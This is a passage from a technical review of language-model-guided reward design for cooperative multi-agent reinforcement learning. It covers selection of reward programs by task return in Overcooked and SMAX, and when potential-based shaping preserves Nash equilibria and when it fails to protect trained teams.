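V-GEPF and LCA both depend on a judge score throughout training without checking it against task success. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, built their method around this check. A language model writes several reward programs for Overcooked, each program trains its own team of cooks, and the programs whose teams earn the highest task return serve as examples for the next round.

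Each program reads information from the game about the latest step and outputs a separate shaping reward for each cook. Before training, an automatic check rejects programs that crash, behave randomly or produce the wrong kind of output, and clips rewards to a fixed range. The language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair a program with an error. New teams then train with MAPPO using the remaining programs, each with the same amount of compute. Each cook receives the task reward plus the weighted shaping reward.

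Urgun and Gungor then rank the programs by task return, excluding the shaping reward. In the switch room, for example, program 1 (shown earlier) gives each agent a reward of 0.1 for every step it spends on its switch. If one agent waits there forever while the other stays away, the discounted return is 10 at γ = 0.99, but the task return is 0. Program 2 gives each agent 0.1 only the first time it reaches its switch. If the door opens, the total is at most 1.2, of which up to 1 is task return. A designer who compared total rewards would therefore choose program 1, even though program 2 ranks higher on task return.

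The language model also receives statistics on how evenly the program paid the two cooks and how closely their behaviour was linked, but these only inform its next attempt and play no part in the selection. Each search had two generations of four programs. Urgun and Gungor ran one in each of four kitchens, with episodes of 200 steps, and report these average task returns:

| Kitchen | Task reward only | Best program, first generation | Best program, second generation |
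|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring, the two kitchens where teams trained on the task reward alone did worst. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to move around a narrow loop without blocking each other.

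The baseline teams received no shaping reward, not even Carroll and colleagues' hand-written bonuses. The gains therefore show that the programs were better than no shaping, but not that a language model writes better rewards than a person. The reported spread is across evaluation episodes, not repeated training runs. Picking the best of several single runs also favours lucky ones, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on average.

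The figures for Coordination Ring are also inconsistent. Urgun and Gungor report an average of 0.15 deliveries for the baseline team, which at 20 points each would give a return of 3, not 13. They also describe a "nearly 12-fold" increase in deliveries, which matches the rise in return from 13 to 153, but the reported deliveries rose 51-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65. The improvement is large by either figure.

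### One program for several kitchens

Those programs were written, selected and tested in the same kitchen. A program's success might depend on details of that floor plan, in which case a designer would need a new search for every new kitchen. *GARDEN* (Urgun, October 2026) tested whether one program could work across a family of related scenarios.

The method has a development phase and a test phase. During development, a language model (GPT-6.1 Sol) works on three scenarios from the family. It can read the source code of the game and of the learning algorithm, study recorded episodes and write its own analysis programs. It can also request up to two trial training runs for each reward program. The model develops two programs in each of three generations, using separate sessions that have no access to each other's work until the next generation.

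Each finished program trains a new team on every development scenario. A fixed formula then chooses the winner:

S(R) = average over scenarios of (J(R) − J_native) / max(|J_native|, 1)

J(R) is the task return of the team trained with program R, and J_native is the return of a team trained with the game's built-in shaping. For example, if J_native is 100, 50 and 200 in three kitchens and J(R) is 150, 75 and 180, the program's score is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.3. Dividing by J_native prevents kitchens with large returns from dominating the average. Win rates are never above 1, so for battles the formula just averages the differences. The language model is not involved in the choice.

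Urgun then froze the winning program and used it to train new teams from scratch in scenarios that the language model had not worked on. Two were the kitchens Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The other two were battles from SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft tasks. In one battle, ten marines face eleven, and in the other, two teams of ten have random unit types and starting positions. Urgun ran training ten times for each program in each scenario, with about five million steps per run.

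The frozen program raised the average task return by 58.2% in the Forced Coordination kitchen and 52.5% in the Counter Circuit kitchen. The baseline was stronger than the one in Urgun and Gungor's study because these teams did receive hand-written bonuses. However, Urgun kept the bonuses constant, whereas the software's standard configuration reduces them during training, so a baseline with that schedule might have done better.

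In the battles, the average win rate rose from 51.0% to 89.9%. Most of the gain came from the marines, who went from winning about a quarter of their battles to nearly all. Urgun also ran two simpler searches with the same number of programs and trial runs. In the fixed-diagnostics search, the language model received only a standard report on training. The other followed Eureka and refined the best earlier program using standard feedback on the parts of its reward.

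| Source of the shaping reward | Ten marines against eleven | Random teams of ten | Average win rate | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | none |
| Eureka-style search | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Fixed-diagnostics search | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 |

All three searches produced programs that transferred well to the marines, so most of the gain over the built-in shaping didn't depend on GARDEN's freer investigation. That investigation added 5.7 percentage points over fixed diagnostics, but GARDEN also made more than eight times as many calls to the language model, and the extra reasoning may explain part of the difference. Urgun ran each search only once, so although the ten training runs show how much results vary with one program, they can't show whether another search would find a program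 as good.

During development, the language model analysed eight recorded episodes from one kitchen and found that the cooks never used the second pot. It then wrote a reward program that took account of which items were needed and shared part of the credit for producing soup between the cooks. The team trained with this program used both pots, and its task return was 33.5% higher.

The second case was a battle of five marines against six. The team trained with the first draft of the reward program won 22 of 256 battles. After analyzing missed chances to shoot, the language model removed a penalty that each marine received for its own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. The team trained with the revised draft won 238 of 256. The individual penalty may have made the marines too cautious, but the results can't confirm this because several terms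 changed at once and each draft had only one training run, with the same random seed. Neither draft became the final program.

The test scenarios were not entirely new. Urgun had looked at one of the two battles in pilot experiments before fixing the design. The two test kitchens have been public since 2019, so the language model's training data may have included them, although the model had no access to them during the search.

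### How the systems differ

| System | Who receives the shaping reward | When the pretrained model runs | What ties the reward to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-GEPF | The whole team equally | CLIP at every step, a larger model every 50 epochs | The task reward stays in the sum, and the shaping reward pays only for changes in potential |
| LCA | Each agent separately | Before training | Key steps taken from the team reward, and rewards for changes in score |
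| Incentive-aware programs | Each agent separately | Between training runs | The task reward stays in the sum, and task return decides which program wins |
| GARDEN | Each agent separately | During development only | As above, with selection across three scenarios and tests on new ones |

Rewarding agents individually can help with credit assignment, but the designer then has to balance individual and team success. *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) has a language model write an individual term and a team term, and each agent's reward is α times the first plus (1 − α) times the second. The model also writes a function that adds useful information to each agent's observations, and an evolutionary search improves the reward and this function between training runs. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, coverage with MAPPO rose from 0.24 to 0.747, though the better observations account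 for some of that. When Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, without the evolutionary search, MAPPO improved by a third but VDN got worse. VDN already divides credit among the agents, and the new reward may have interfered with that.

Whether a mistake can be caught depends on when the pretrained model makes its judgements. In V-GEPF, CLIP scores every state that the football team reaches, including strange ones, but nothing compares those scores with the team's results. LCA's scoring network learns from states collected in advance, so it has to extrapolate once the agents behave differently. With reward programs, each trial run can show whether a high shaping reward leads to success.

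Selecting by task return is the most direct protection against proxy exploitation in any of these systems, but it has two requirements. At least one trial team has to succeed occasionally, because selection can't rank the programs if they all lead to a task return of zero. The task return also has to capture everything the designer wants. If one football team passes well and another relies on a single dribbler, and both win equally often, task return can't distinguish them. Ma and colleagues used CLIP for this reason.

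A designer without a suitable task return can use a pretrained model to judge whether a trained team has succeeded. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of robots. A language model splits a task into stages and writes a program for each that rewards the team as a whole. A vision-language model then reviews pictures and measurements of the trained robots and decides whether they can move on to the next stage. If they can't, it suggests changes to the reward program, for up to three rounds. In simulation, robot arms trained this way lifted a pot together in 95% of attempts, compared with 41% for Eureka, although both figures average only the best three of five training runs.

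This arrangement depends on the reviewing model rejecting failures. Choi and colleagues checked 35 of its verdicts on the final tasks and found that it wrongly rejected five successes but accepted none of the 23 failures. That is encouraging, but 23 cases are too few to rule out false positives. A model that wrongly accepted 12% of failures would have about a one in twenty chance of rejecting all 23. They also found that the model relied more on the measurements than on the pictures, so it could miss a failure that shows only in the pictures.

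## What does potential-based shaping guarantee when several agents learn?

Even a careful check can miss some of a judge's false positives, which then enter the reward. With a single agent, potential-based shaping limits the harm, because no mistake by the judge can change which policy is best. The guarantee is weaker for teams, because shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged but can change which of them the agents learn.

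### Why the shaping rewards cancel out

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything cancels except the two ends, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum:

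shaped return = task return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return is the task return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The intermediate potentials cancel only if γ in the shaping reward is the agent's discount factor.

Ng, Harada and Russell used this form to prove that shaping preserves a single agent's best policies. The same reasoning applies in the middle of an episode. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), so the best action in that state is still the best.

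In the switch room, suppose the judge gives 0.2 to the starting position and 0.8 to both agents standing beside their switches. To keep the arithmetic short, let one step take both agents from the start to those squares. If the designer pays out the raw judge score at every step, 100 steps of loitering there are worth

0.8 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... + 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 50.7

With the same scores as potentials, the agents receive 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.592 for arriving beside the switches. Each further step there gives them −0.008, and 98 such steps add up to −0.496 after discounting. When time runs out, the final state's potential counts as zero, so the last step gives −0.8, or −0.296 after discounting. The total is 0.592 − 0.496 − 0.296 = −0.2.

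Any other path through the room also gives a total shaping reward of −0.2, even if the team opens the door. The table compares a team that loiters with one that waits beside the switches and opens the door on step 10, assuming the judge scores the open door 1.

| Reward | Opening the door on step 10 | Loitering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.91 | 0 |
| Task reward plus raw judge score | 8.7 | 50.7 |
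| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.71 | −0.2 |

The designer doesn't need to find a safe weight for the judge score either. Multiplying the shaping reward by ρ is the same as using the potential ρΦ, which also cancels out. The weight still affects how quickly agents learn.

### From one agent to several

With several agents there is often no single best policy for each of them, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. The guarantee for teams is therefore about Nash equilibria. Two groups proved it independently: Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Suppose each agent i receives its usual reward plus

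F_i(s, s′) = γΦ_i(s′) − Φ_i(s)

With potential-based shaping, the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original game. Each agent can have its own potential function, and some agents can go without one.

The proof reduces the game to the single-agent case. If the policies of all agents except A are fixed, those agents are part of A's environment, and the telescoping sum applies to A's rewards. Shaping then lowers A's expected return by Φ_A(s₀) whatever policy A chooses, so A's best responses don't change. The same argument applies to every agent, so shaping cannot add or remove a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need to share a potential function, because each agent's potential function appears only in its own reward.

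Lu and colleagues work with action values instead of whole episodes. They subtract Φ_i(s) from both sides of the inequality that defines an equilibrium in each state, then show that the resulting values are exactly those of the shaped game. Devlin and Kudenko add that the same argument should hold when agents see only part of the state, if the potential depends on what they observe.

Giving each agent its own potential helps with credit assignment. In the switch room, Φ_A could be 0.5 when agent A is on its own switch and 0 otherwise, with a matching Φ_B for agent B. If A steps onto its switch as B steps off, A receives a shaping reward of 0.495 and B receives −0.5. Each agent thus gets feedback on its own move, which is also the goal of LCA, and the equilibria don't change.

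The theorem requires each agent's shaping reward to be potential-based. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) rely on the theorem for a method that learns to divide a team's final reward among time steps and agents. They argue that this division is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Shares that merely added up to the correct team total would not be enough, because an agent whose own share didn't reflect the team's success could have a different best response.

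The guarantee also covers bad equilibria. In the switch room, both agents staying away from their switches remains an equilibrium under shaping. An agent that goes to its switch alone collects 0.495 in shaping reward on arrival but loses all of it by the end of the episode. Shaping can still get both agents to their switches early in training, so that they discover the door.

### What happens without the potential-based form

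Lu and colleagues also prove that any shaping reward that isn't potential-based changes an agent's equilibrium policy in at least one game.

Their proof constructs such a game from three states. One player chooses whether to reach the last state directly or through the middle one, and the other players' actions have no effect. Under potential-based shaping, the two routes would always earn the same total shaping reward, because they start and end in the same states. Suppose instead that the direct route earns no shaping reward and the detour earns 0.1. Lu and colleagues set the task reward to half the difference between these shaping rewards (here 0.05) for the direct route and to 0 for the detour. The direct route is then better without shaping, by 0.05 to 0, but shaping makes the detour better, by 0.1 to 0.05.

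The converse only establishes that a reward of another form fails in some game, which may not be the one the designer cares about. For example, a bonus of 0.001 for the first visit to a switch isn't potential-based, but it's too small to make any other behaviour better than opening the door promptly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given single-agent task, but a designer has to know a good deal about the task to use that full set. Potential-based shaping is safe without such knowledge, so it suits a judge whose mistakes nobody can list in advance.

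### Why the last state has to count as zero

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, they telescope and leave the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on the final state. Agents can influence where an episode ends, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that leaving this term in can change which policy is optimal.

In his single-agent example, one goal has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while a second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The step into the first goal earns 100 + 10γ, and the step into the second earns 1,000γ. The agent prefers the second goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero restores the correct choice.

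The same mistake can create a new equilibrium for a team. Grześ uses a two-move game that Devlin and Kudenko had studied. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Without shaping, a mismatch is never an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to take the safe branch. Grześ ends the game after two moves and gives the mismatch state a large potential M and every other state a potential of zero. If M = 30 and there is no discounting, a mismatch earns −10 + 30 = 20, which is more than the 9 from the safe branch or the 10 from matching, so mismatching becomes an equilibrium.

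The rule also applies when the program cuts off an episode at a time limit. The last state then has a potential of zero, even if it keeps its usual potential when an episode passes through it. If the designer of the switch room forgot this, 100 steps of loitering would earn a total shaping reward of about 0.09 instead of −0.2.

If the agents step from the squares beside the switches onto the switches, the shaping reward for that step is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Together with the task reward of 1, they receive only 0.2 for opening the door. The deduction is needed to fully cancel the shaping reward they earned for getting close.

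### Judges that change during training

The 2011 proofs assume that a state's potential never changes, but many judges break this assumption. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep retraining their scoring model as the agent explores, and V-GEPF switches between instructions.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that a changing potential preserves the guarantee for one agent or several, if the program scores each state at the time the agent arrives there. The shaping reward is then

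F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. The sum still telescopes, because the program subtracts exactly the potential that it added one step earlier.

For example, suppose two agents arrive beside their switches and the judge scores that state 0.8. The designer then updates the judge, which now scores the same state 0.5. When the agents leave, the program should still subtract 0.8. If it rescores the state and subtracts 0.5, the agents keep an extra 0.3 before discounting, and the ranking of policies may change.

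Researchers had previously argued that an agent couldn't settle on a policy until its potential function had settled. Devlin and Kudenko show that it can, because the potential cancels out even if it keeps changing.

Potential-based shaping needs a further extension to cover a judge that scores a video of the episode so far, because the score depends on more than the current state. Forbes and colleagues provide one for single agents in episodic tasks. Their potential can depend on anything the agent has done so far, even in earlier episodes, but not on what it does later, and it must meet a condition at the end of the episode.

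Shaping is harder when the potential depends on the action as well as the state, because the telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), where a₀ is the first action. This term differs between actions, so an action that the judge rates highly starts at a disadvantage. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003 to correct this by adding the potential back whenever the agent compares actions. Forbes and colleagues describe a later method that combined potentials for actions with potentials that change over time. Its inventors believed it kept the guarantee, but Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the guarantee holds only for the first action of an episode.

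### A first guess at the value of each state

The shaping rewards help even though they cancel out, because they arrive early. An agent receives 0.592 for approaching its switch long before it has learned anything about the door.

Devlin and Kudenko make this precise for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. They extend Wiewiora's 2003 single-agent result. Given the same experiences, a shaped agent behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose table starts at Φ(s) instead of zero. This holds for any number of learning agents, as long as the potential stays fixed. The potential function is therefore an initial estimate of each state's value, which the agent corrects as it learns.

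Lu and colleagues also show that if Φ_i(s) equals the return that agent i can expect from state s at equilibrium, the agent can choose well by considering only its next reward, including shaping. But if a game has several equilibria with different returns, each gives a different potential with this property. Before asking a judge how promising a state is, a designer therefore has to decide which equilibrium the question is about.

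For a single Q-learning agent that explores enough, a poor potential only slows learning. Müller and Kudenko rely on this when they claim that a poor judge slows learning without harming the final policy. The result doesn't carry over to teams, because one agent's early behaviour affects what its partners learn.

### Stag or hare

Suppose two hunters share a reward of 4 if both hunt a stag, 2 if both hunt hares and 0 if they hunt different animals. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium. Both hunting hares is also a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone reduces the reward from 2 to 0.

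If an agent's partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hares earns 2(1 − p). Stag is the better choice if p is above 1/3.

In a game with a single move, potential-based shaping has no effect on this choice, because every action ends the episode and lowers the return by Φ(s₀). Suppose instead that the agents first walk to a forest, where the stag lives, or to a meadow full of hares, and a judge scores their positions on the way. Shaping lowers both plans' expected returns by the same amount, so the threshold is still 1/3. But shaping can change p while the agents are learning.

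Agents that start by choosing at random have p = 1/2. Hunting stag then earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 1, so the agents tend to learn to hunt stag. Suppose the judge gives the meadow a high score, perhaps because two agents in an open field look like a team. In early episodes, the agents are rewarded for walking to the meadow and have not yet learned that they will lose this reward when the episode ends, so they go there more often and p falls. At p = 0.2, hunting stag earns 0.8 and hunting hares earns 1.6, so even an agent that has corrected the judge's mistake should now hunt hares. The team ends up earning 2 instead of 4, even though the theorem still holds.

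A judge that rated the forest higher would help the team for the same reason. Devlin and Kudenko observed both effects in their game with the safe and risky branches. Pairs of Q-learning agents converged to the best outcome 72% of the time without shaping, 100% with a helpful potential and 0% with a misleading one.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that a team with a shared reward can be treated as one large agent choosing joint actions if a central planner controls it, but not if its agents learn independently. The stronger guarantee therefore carries over only to the centrally planned team. A planner that controls both hunters can compare the joint actions directly and pick the one worth 4. Separate learners each choose without controlling the other, and knowing the best possible return doesn't determine what each will do. MAPPO's agents also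 act separately, so the guarantee about equilibria is the relevant one for them.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach an equilibrium. According to Devlin and Kudenko, whether they do depends on the learning algorithm. Garrido-Merchán discusses impossibility results that rule out a general guarantee for agents that adapt without access to one another's rewards.

### When the task reward does not favour cooperation

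In the stag hunt, the best outcome was already an equilibrium. If cooperation is not an equilibrium under the task reward, potential-based shaping can't turn it into one.

Suppose each of two agents can give up 3 units of reward to help, and each act of help gives both agents 2 units. If both help, each gets 4 − 3 = 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. But helping changes an agent's own reward by 2 − 3 = −1 whatever its partner does, so neither agent should help in a single round. With potential-based shaping, each agent would still get 1 more by refusing, even if the designer used a judge that gives its highest score to scenes of mutual help.

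Repeating a game can make cooperation an equilibrium, because agents can respond to what their partners did earlier. Shaping can then make that equilibrium easier to find. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same conflict of interests. In that study, an agent with potential-based shaping led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

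The designer has to change the game to make helping worthwhile in a single round, for example by giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. Helping then brings an agent 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so both agents should help. This bonus is not potential-based, and it works because it changes the equilibria.

The designer then has no theorem to rely on, and such a bonus can also destroy cooperation that the task reward already supported. In the switch room, suppose agent A receives a bonus of 0.1 for every step that B spends on its switch. If B waits there, A's best response is no longer to step onto its own switch, which would open the door and earn 1 but end the bonus. A does better by staying off its switch forever and collecting a discounted total of 10.

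The designer can avoid this by including B's position in A's potential function. A then receives 0.099 when B steps onto its switch and loses it again by the end of the episode, so opening the door is still A's best response.

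## When does the guarantee fail to protect the trained agents?

The theorem covers only shaping rewards of one exact form, and it describes the agents' best policies rather than the policies that training finds. Some systems depart slightly from that form, and every training run stops after a finite number of steps. Either can allow a judge's mistakes to affect the agents' behaviour.

### A missing discount factor

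LCA, the credit assignment method of Lin and colleagues, pays each agent the plain change in its score, σ(s′) − σ(s), without multiplying the new score by γ. A little algebra shows what this adds:

σ(s′) − σ(s) = [γσ(s′) − σ(s)] + (1 − γ)σ(s′)

The bracketed expression is proper potential-based shaping, which cancels over an episode. The last term does not cancel, and at γ = 0.99 it adds 1% of the raw judge score to the agent's reward at every step.

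In the switch room, suppose again that one step takes both agents from the start, which the judge scores 0.2, to the squares beside their switches, which it scores 0.8. They receive a shaping reward of 0.6 and keep it however long they stay there. With proper shaping, their total shaping reward for the episode would be −0.2.

If the designer adds the task reward of 1, opening the door from those squares earns 1 plus the change in score. The team should then open the door unless the judge scores loitering more than 1 above the open door. Scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, but scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula can. Their gap reaches 1 when the judge prefers loitering to the open door in about 73% of comparisons. This failure is derived from the formula, and Lin and colleagues did not observe it.

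Their formula for an agent's reward also omits the task reward. If agents train on that formula alone, proper shaping would have no lasting effect on what they learn, because every policy would earn the same total from it. Only the leftover share of the raw score would distinguish good policies from bad ones, and no task reward would outweigh a false positive.

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) used the same undiscounted form with teams of up to eight agents. The agents carry items around a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines, and each item must be processed at several machines. In most of the experiments, the shaping used γ = 1 while the agents learned with γ = 0.95, so 5% of the raw potential remained in the agents' reward at every step.

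Ritz and colleagues call the practical effect "negligible", based on a separate scenario in which six agents learned with γ = 1 throughout, so that the two values matched. That scenario is a weak comparison because it also introduced emergency signals. Their potential was also hand-written from events such as finished tasks and collisions, so a high potential usually meant real progress, and a little extra reward for real progress does no great harm. A judge that makes mistakes would give the same extra reward for false positives, which this experiment could not test.

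### No charge for standing still

As an exception to its formula, LCA gives zero to an agent that stands still, even if its partner's move has changed its score. This exception removes some of the deductions that make shaping rewards cancel.

Suppose two agents are each at one of two switches, left or right, and one move takes an agent to the other switch. The judge sensibly scores a state 1 when the agents are at different switches and 0 when they are at the same one. Both agents start at the left switch and take turns to move.

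| Step | Move | Score afterwards | A's reward in LCA | A's reward without the exception | B's reward in LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A goes right | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | B goes right | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | A goes left | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | B goes left | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | +2 | 0 | −2 |

After four steps, both agents are back where they started, and A has gained 2. If the cycle repeats forever, A gets a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99, although nobody has triggered a switch. Without the exception, A would lose each gain as soon as B moved, so the rewards would cancel.

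This cycle is also a derivation, and Lin and colleagues don't report seeing it. B loses as much as A gains, so B has a strong reason to stop, and the cycle is not an equilibrium. It could still distort learning early on, when B moves more or less at random and A can gain by sidestepping B. The danger is greater when the agents have separate scoring networks, as in Lin and colleagues' rescue task. If B's network mistakenly scored sharing a switch above separating, B would also gain from each of its moves, and neither agent would have a reason to stop.

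### The last state and the agents' history

Grześ's rule requires the final state's score to be set to zero. Lin and colleagues' formula has a special case for standing still but none for the final state, so the agents also keep the score of whatever state an episode ends in. When an episode ends at a time limit, this favours teams that finish in a position the judge scores highly.

A final potential other than zero can also be safe. Forbes and colleagues show that a single agent's best policies stay the same if γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the agent's action at time t, where N is the end of the episode. A final potential of zero satisfies this condition for ordinary potentials. So does a final potential that cancels all the shaping rewards the agent has received.

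This second option allows rewards that depend on the agent's history, such as ratings of a video of the episode so far. The designer can add a rating to the reward at each step, if the program subtracts every rating later in the episode. Because of discounting, a rating subtracted k steps later has to be multiplied by 1/γ^k. The program can subtract each rating after one step, which is nearly the same as ordinary potential-based shaping, or after ten steps, or it can subtract them all at the end.

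A judge that scores each frame after processing the whole episode can break the guarantee, because its scores can depend on what the agents did later. Suppose it gives the first frame 0.9 if the door eventually opens and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the designer uses these scores as potentials. Ignoring discounting, the shaping rewards add up to −0.9 in a successful episode and −0.1 in a failed one. The advantage of success shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and doubling the weight of the shaping reward would give failure the higher total reward. The guarantee fails because it requires the initial potential to be the same for every policy, and here that potential depends on what the agents do.

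### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the judge changes, the stored shaping rewards become out of date.

Suppose the buffer contains an old move from the start to the squares beside the switches that earned the agents 0.592. The designer then updates the judge, which now scores those squares 0.5. A new move back to the start earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.302. An algorithm that learns from both records will estimate that a round trip earns 0.29, although no agent could earn this with either version of the judge. Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials doesn't rule this out, because it covers rewards in the order an agent receives them, and the buffer mixes rewards from different times.

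Müller and Kudenko avoid the problem by recomputing all the shaping rewards in the buffer whenever they retrain the potential function. Their buffer holds 200,000 transitions and they collect new labels every 4,000 steps, so it could otherwise contain rewards from about 50 versions of the potential. However, recomputing means the agent's rewards keep changing as it learns, which they note may slow convergence.

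MAPPO is less exposed because it discards its data after a few updates. The value-decomposition algorithms QMIX and VDN use replay buffers, so a team trained with either algorithm would need the same correction if its judge changes during training.

### Before the shaping rewards cancel

Shaping rewards can cancel exactly and still stop an agent from learning in the time available. Forbes and colleagues tested this with a single agent in an eight-by-eight grid, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They added an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. The agent can collect more of it by waiting around, so the bonus changes the best policy. They then applied several corrections that preserve the best policy. In the setting with the largest discounted incentive to wait, episodes had these average lengths at the end of training:

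| Reward | Steps per episode (limit 640) |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 634.8 |
| Task reward plus bonus | 62.0 |
| Bonus deducted at the end | 634.7 |
| Bonus minus its running average, deducted at the end | 51.2 |
| Bonus deducted ten steps later | 37.6 |
| Bonus deducted one step later | 35.7 |

With the uncorrected bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal, but by a slow route. Deducting the bonus at the end preserved the best policy in theory, but in practice the agent did no better than with no bonus. With γ = 0.995, a payment on the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a deduction about 25 times as large on the last. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from such deductions that the later parts of an episode are bad, even when the goal is there. All these rewards except the uncorrected bonus have the same best policies, but the results range from near-total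 failure to a direct route.

The weight of the shaping reward raises a similar problem. In theory it doesn't matter, but Ma and colleagues' football team won less often when they doubled the weight from 0.5 to 1. One possible explanation is how MAPPO assigns credit to actions. It adds up the rewards that follow an action, multiplying a reward k steps later by (γλ)^k, and uses its second network, the critic, to estimate the rest. Ma and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.95, so γλ is about 0.945.

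Until the critic has learned to predict the shaping rewards, the algorithm therefore discounts them at the wrong rate. The same algebra as before gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γλΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ(1 − λ)Φ(s′)

The bracket cancels, and the last term is about 5% of the raw CLIP score per step. If the score stays constant, these leftovers add up to about 0.9 times the score. For a while, then, moves to high-scoring positions look valuable in themselves, even though the reward has the correct form. The leftovers disappear once the critic learns that shaping lowers the future return from each state by Φ(s). This derivation fits Ma and colleagues' explanation that the shaping reward had drowned out the reward for goals, but they did not test it.

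A large potential can also give the step that reaches the goal a negative reward. If the squares beside the switches had a potential of 1.5, opening the door would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Opening it would still be optimal, because the agents received the 1.5 when they approached the switches. But agents that haven't yet connected the two rewards could learn to avoid the door. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap the potential at 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, so that reaching the goal always earns a positive reward.

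The timing of rewards matters for teams as well. In one of Ritz and colleagues' scenarios, six agents had to freeze during emergency signals, although ignoring the signals would have let them finish sooner. Teams that faced every penalty from the start learned to freeze but did not finish their items within the 50 steps allowed. Other teams learned the basic task first, with penalties for emergencies, collisions and using the wrong machine added halfway through training, and they learned both to freeze and to finish in time. Both groups had the same rewards by the end, so the difference came from when the penalties were introduced. However, Ritz and colleagues had no separate task reward, so their results show how much the order of rewards can matter but do not test the theorem.

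### One optimum, several playing styles

Ma and colleagues prove that their CLIP-based potential leaves the best policies and Nash equilibria unchanged, yet their football teams played differently depending on the instruction. This seems odd if all the shaping rewards cancel.

One explanation is that football has many equilibria and that, as in the stag hunt, shaping can influence which of them a team learns.

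Another explanation is that the teams had not reached optimal policies when training stopped. Ma and colleagues describe the teams trained without CLIP as stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve even though a very different policy would do better. While one player dribbled, the others ran to the far side of the pitch or gathered in a corner. The teams found this strategy easily but had trouble abandoning it, because passing helps only after several players have learned to move into useful positions.

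The team with the expected-threat potential got stuck in the same way, although it also received potential-based shaping. Preserving the best policy therefore doesn't help a team find it. V-GEPF's team may have escaped because its instructions rewarded formation and passing before these had produced goals.

Ma and colleagues also recorded the average potential during one training run, and it rose after each change of instruction. Potential-based shaping adds no extra reward for this over a whole episode. CLIP may give better football higher scores, or the players may have been learning to reach high-scoring positions before the critic's value estimates had adjusted. The recording can't distinguish between these explanations.

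Both explanations for the playing styles also apply to a judge's mistakes. A false positive can have a lasting effect on how a team plays, just as an instruction to dribble can. If CLIP gave high scores to three neat lines of players standing too far apart to pass, the team could finish training in that formation even though the theorem still held.

### One judge, used in two ways

Müller and Kudenko tested how much protection potential-based shaping gives in practice. They trained a single simulated robot arm on seven tasks, using a score fitted to the judge's preferences. One version gave the agent this score directly as a reward, and the other, named VLM-PBRS, used it as a potential function. Both versions kept the task reward, so they differed mainly in the form of the extra reward.

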